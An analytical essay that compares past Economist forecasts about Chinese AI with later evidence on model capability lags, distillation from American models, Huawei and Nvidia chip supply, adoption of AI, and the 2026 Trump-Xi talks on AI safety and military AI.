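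In the opinion article *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, Huang and Frederik Anseel (2026) argue for engagement on different grounds. They say any meaningful debate about AI must include China, where the same experiment is running faster, on a larger scale and with different results. This is a reason to learn from China whatever its leaders' motives, but it doesn't follow that other governments should accept Chinese proposals for governing AI.

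That requires forms of co-operation that need little trust, and some exist. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, has pointed out that two governments reading the same technical papers may both respond sensibly without co-ordinating. They could also agree on how to test models for dangerous behaviour, with each keeping its own results private. Sharing results and checking that the other side was honest would be much harder, and might require inspections or reports on data-centre activity to an international umpire.

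The record of AI talks between America and China is discouraging. When American security officials and technical experts went to Geneva in 2024, China sent political officials who, according to people familiar with the meeting, refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. Ryan Fedasiuk, who worked in the Biden administration, thinks China's stated concerns about safety are a performance meant to make America look bad. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, says China might hold back even if it is sincere, as its strategists distrust agreements with a country whose technology is better, partly because they remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century. Yet later in 2024, while the dispute over chips continued, the two countries made a narrow promise that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons.

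The May column supports the case for co-operation more than the July article does. If Chinese officials are worried about jobs, accidents and agents that act without supervision, they have their own reasons to want rules for AI, and foreign governments could work with them on that basis without believing the talk of harmony. The July article describes a state that uses talk of openness to pursue clear goals. Chaguan describes officials who let things run, take fright and then clamp down too hard. The Manus affair fits either description. Regulators stepped in only after Meta had bought the company, which looks like the late over-correction that Chaguan describes, but they were protecting China's hold on its technology.

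The register of AI agents is similarly ambiguous. It could help officials trace an agent that had caused an accident. According to the July article, regulators also test agents for political compliance, and a register would help them find those agents.

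## How the judgments on Chinese AI compare with the record

The Economist's clearest early forecasts about Chinese AI appeared outside Chaguan, in unsigned articles. They are useful for comparison because Chaguan's columnists seldom made claims about AI that readers could later check.

The Economist's *In search of mastery. Can China create a world-beating AI industry?* (2022) argued that China was unlikely to do so soon. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had built Wu Dao 2.0, a language model that wrote convincing classical poetry. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The Economist saw it as an improvement on an existing technology and expected China to stay behind, for three reasons. Officials wasted subsidies on firms that only pretended to work on AI. About a third of the world's top AI researchers came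 from China, but only a tenth worked there. And American restrictions were making it harder for Chinese firms to get advanced chips, while learning to make their own would take years, if they managed it at all.

*Welcome to ChatCCP* followed in April 2023, a week after China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to submit a security assessment before using such a product and would be responsible for its output, which could not subvert state power or harm national unity. Those terms are hard for a chatbot to meet because chatbots often make things up. The article reported one opinion that the rules would obstruct innovation and another that Chinese ingenuity would get round them, as it had with the internet.

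### Political control and strong models

Twenty months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. It scored 94.1 on a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In October 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, behind only the American company Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

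Chinese companies managed this while regulators kept testing their products with tricky political questions. Strict political control and strong AI can therefore coexist, and anyone who expected in 2023 that the rules would crush the industry was wrong. The Economist had asked a question without answering it, so it made no forecast to judge. No one knows how good the models would be if their makers had less to fear from the censors.

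The control is also selective. A state can be strict about what a model says on Taiwan and much less strict about hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI works for a rival government, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, found something similar in a later version, GLM-5.3. According to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

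### How far behind?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. He takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days since.

Kimi scored 337 on the index he used, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, had reached around 1 September. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, although neither score had changed. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

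A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a figure without a date means little. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been offering Kimi through its own service since 23 October, and counting to that day gives only 52 days.

Epoch AI used the same approach for cybersecurity and found a longer lag. In mid-October the best open-weight model on its index was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. Closed models had therefore passed GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

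The two estimates are compatible. Raschka measured general ability in December, using Kimi, while Epoch AI measured hacking in October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Epoch found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, close to Raschka's figure.

The evidence does not suggest that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders on cybersecurity, where it matched an American model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched one from December 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, which complicates comparisons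 using Kimi.

The choice of test probably matters most. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, the three-month figure for Kimi understates its lag.

These comparisons are also between open and closed models, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, roughly three months further behind than Kimi. Raschka points out that American companies may also have had stronger unreleased models.

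On any of these measures, the main forecast of January 2022 held for almost five years. China has a very good AI industry, but it does not have the best models. The Economist was too pessimistic in suggesting that Chinese firms might be left stranded while others made the important advances. The Chaguan columnist who called China's capacity for innovation "extremely impressive" in October 2025 was more accurate, though that judgment is too vague to be proved wrong.

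### Learning from American models

Some of China's progress came from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for an article AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as they like.

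Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In July 2026 American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended the technique as standard and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing concrete.

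An American official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work disagreed, and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also helped. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a way to measure how much distillation had contributed.

American companies then tightened their defences, which provided a rough test. If Chinese firms depended on distillation, their progress should have slowed. For two months they released little of note, and many people took this as proof. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, called it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and cited Moonshot's statement that the gains in its previous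 model came from original design. Two quiet months prove little, and one good release also proves little because Moonshot could have gathered training material before the defences went up. But according to Maier, Moonshot attributed much of the improvement to extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That takes computing power and skill as well as good examples.

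The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, distillation helps explain why China can stay a few months behind the leaders but not overtake them.

### Chips

The 2022 article's warning about chips has proved the most accurate. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, while Nvidia, America's leading designer, will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, they conclude that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

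They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because of export controls. Its chip manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by connecting 8,192 chips in one system, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72. But chips far apart in the system exchange data more slowly.

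Within China, Huawei is doing much better. Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). An investor's summary of the same data, AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), says Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose by 86%, to 572,000. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributed Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and the push for self-reliance.

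Those figures count every chip equally, however powerful it is. Li (2026) separates overall share from frontier training in the headline, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese companies can use domestic chips for much of their work and still want Nvidia's to train their most advanced models.

Export controls kept Nvidia's best products out of China, which brought Huawei customers it might otherwise have struggled to win. But they also denied Huawei's manufacturer the machines it needed to serve those customers well. The policy has worked so far if Washington's aim was to keep Chinese labs short of computing power, but it is failing if the aim was to keep China buying American chips. China had begun its drive for self-reliance before the broad controls of October 2022, so the controls don't fully explain Huawei's growth.

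Rennie was right in April 2023 that Xi was serious about self-reliance, although he gave no idea how long it would take. His prediction that decoupling would "not be easily avoided" has held for advanced chips. Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. The prediction was too vague about the relationship as a whole, since the two governments agreed to cut tariffs that same week. Nvidia's decline is a poor test of his 2024 remark that foreign firms expected to be welcome only until Chinese ones could do the same job, because America did much of the excluding.

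### Who uses AI?

In October 2025 Chaguan warned about relying on patents. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, had made a related argument in 2023 about what he called China's diffusion deficit. He argued that a technology like electricity or AI makes a country more powerful when firms throughout the economy use it, and that China was worse at spreading inventions than at producing them. He concluded that anyone who judged China by its patents and research papers would overrate it, as people had once overrated the Soviet Union.

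Chinese officials and companies have since been working on this weakness. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, and that Beijing was encouraging it to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing. A small model that does one job well needs much less computing power than a leading chatbot, which suits a country short of chips. Hardware supply is growing too. According to AdValorem's summary, about 2 million AI chips were shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and IDC expected growth of 19% for the year.

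But this evidence of effort and capacity doesn't show how many Chinese factories use AI or whether they produce more with it. A fair comparison would require surveying firms in both countries with the same questions. The claim that China is ahead in AI diffusion is unproven, and the gap Ding described may have narrowed without closing.

The May 2026 column, by contrast, described officials who usually choose caution. That description fits self-driving cars and AI agents, where failures are easy to see, but it fits manufacturing less well because the government is pushing firms there to adopt AI.

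Chinese models have also spread abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, observed in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models, so American and Chinese developers were borrowing from each other.

Price can't fully explain the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. According to Willison, Moonshot charged the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro at launch as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. But a company that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it and choose where to run it, which OpenAI's customers can't do with Sol.

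Rennie wrote in 2023 that Xi wanted other countries to depend on Chinese supply chains. Some American companies now depend on Chinese models, but models they have already downloaded give Beijing less leverage than solar panels or rare earths do. The unsigned Economist article of July 2026 predicted that the party would choose control over openness if the two clashed. Moonshot still released Kimi's weights in November, as it had promised. The release doesn't refute the prediction, which was conditional. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the company's own service.

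### The Trump-Xi talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

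Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they discussed superintelligence without discussing what the term meant. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

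This promise covers many more decisions than the 2024 promise that humans would control nuclear weapons, and it is much vaguer. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that someone once approved the software. Neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is keeping the promise.

The leaders also disagreed about wider rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control. Xi's position sounds more co-operative, but he gave up nothing by taking it, and the July article's complaint about vapid phrases still applies. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss AI safety while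 the two governments were fighting over chips. The governments did discuss it in 2026 despite that dispute, so anyone who expected them to refuse was wrong.

Rennie's November 2025 report from Beijing matches later events fairly well. His sources thought Trump was useful to China but unreliable. In the following year Trump met Xi three times and agreed to tariff cuts worth roughly $60 billion, but his government tightened chip restrictions three days before the last meeting.
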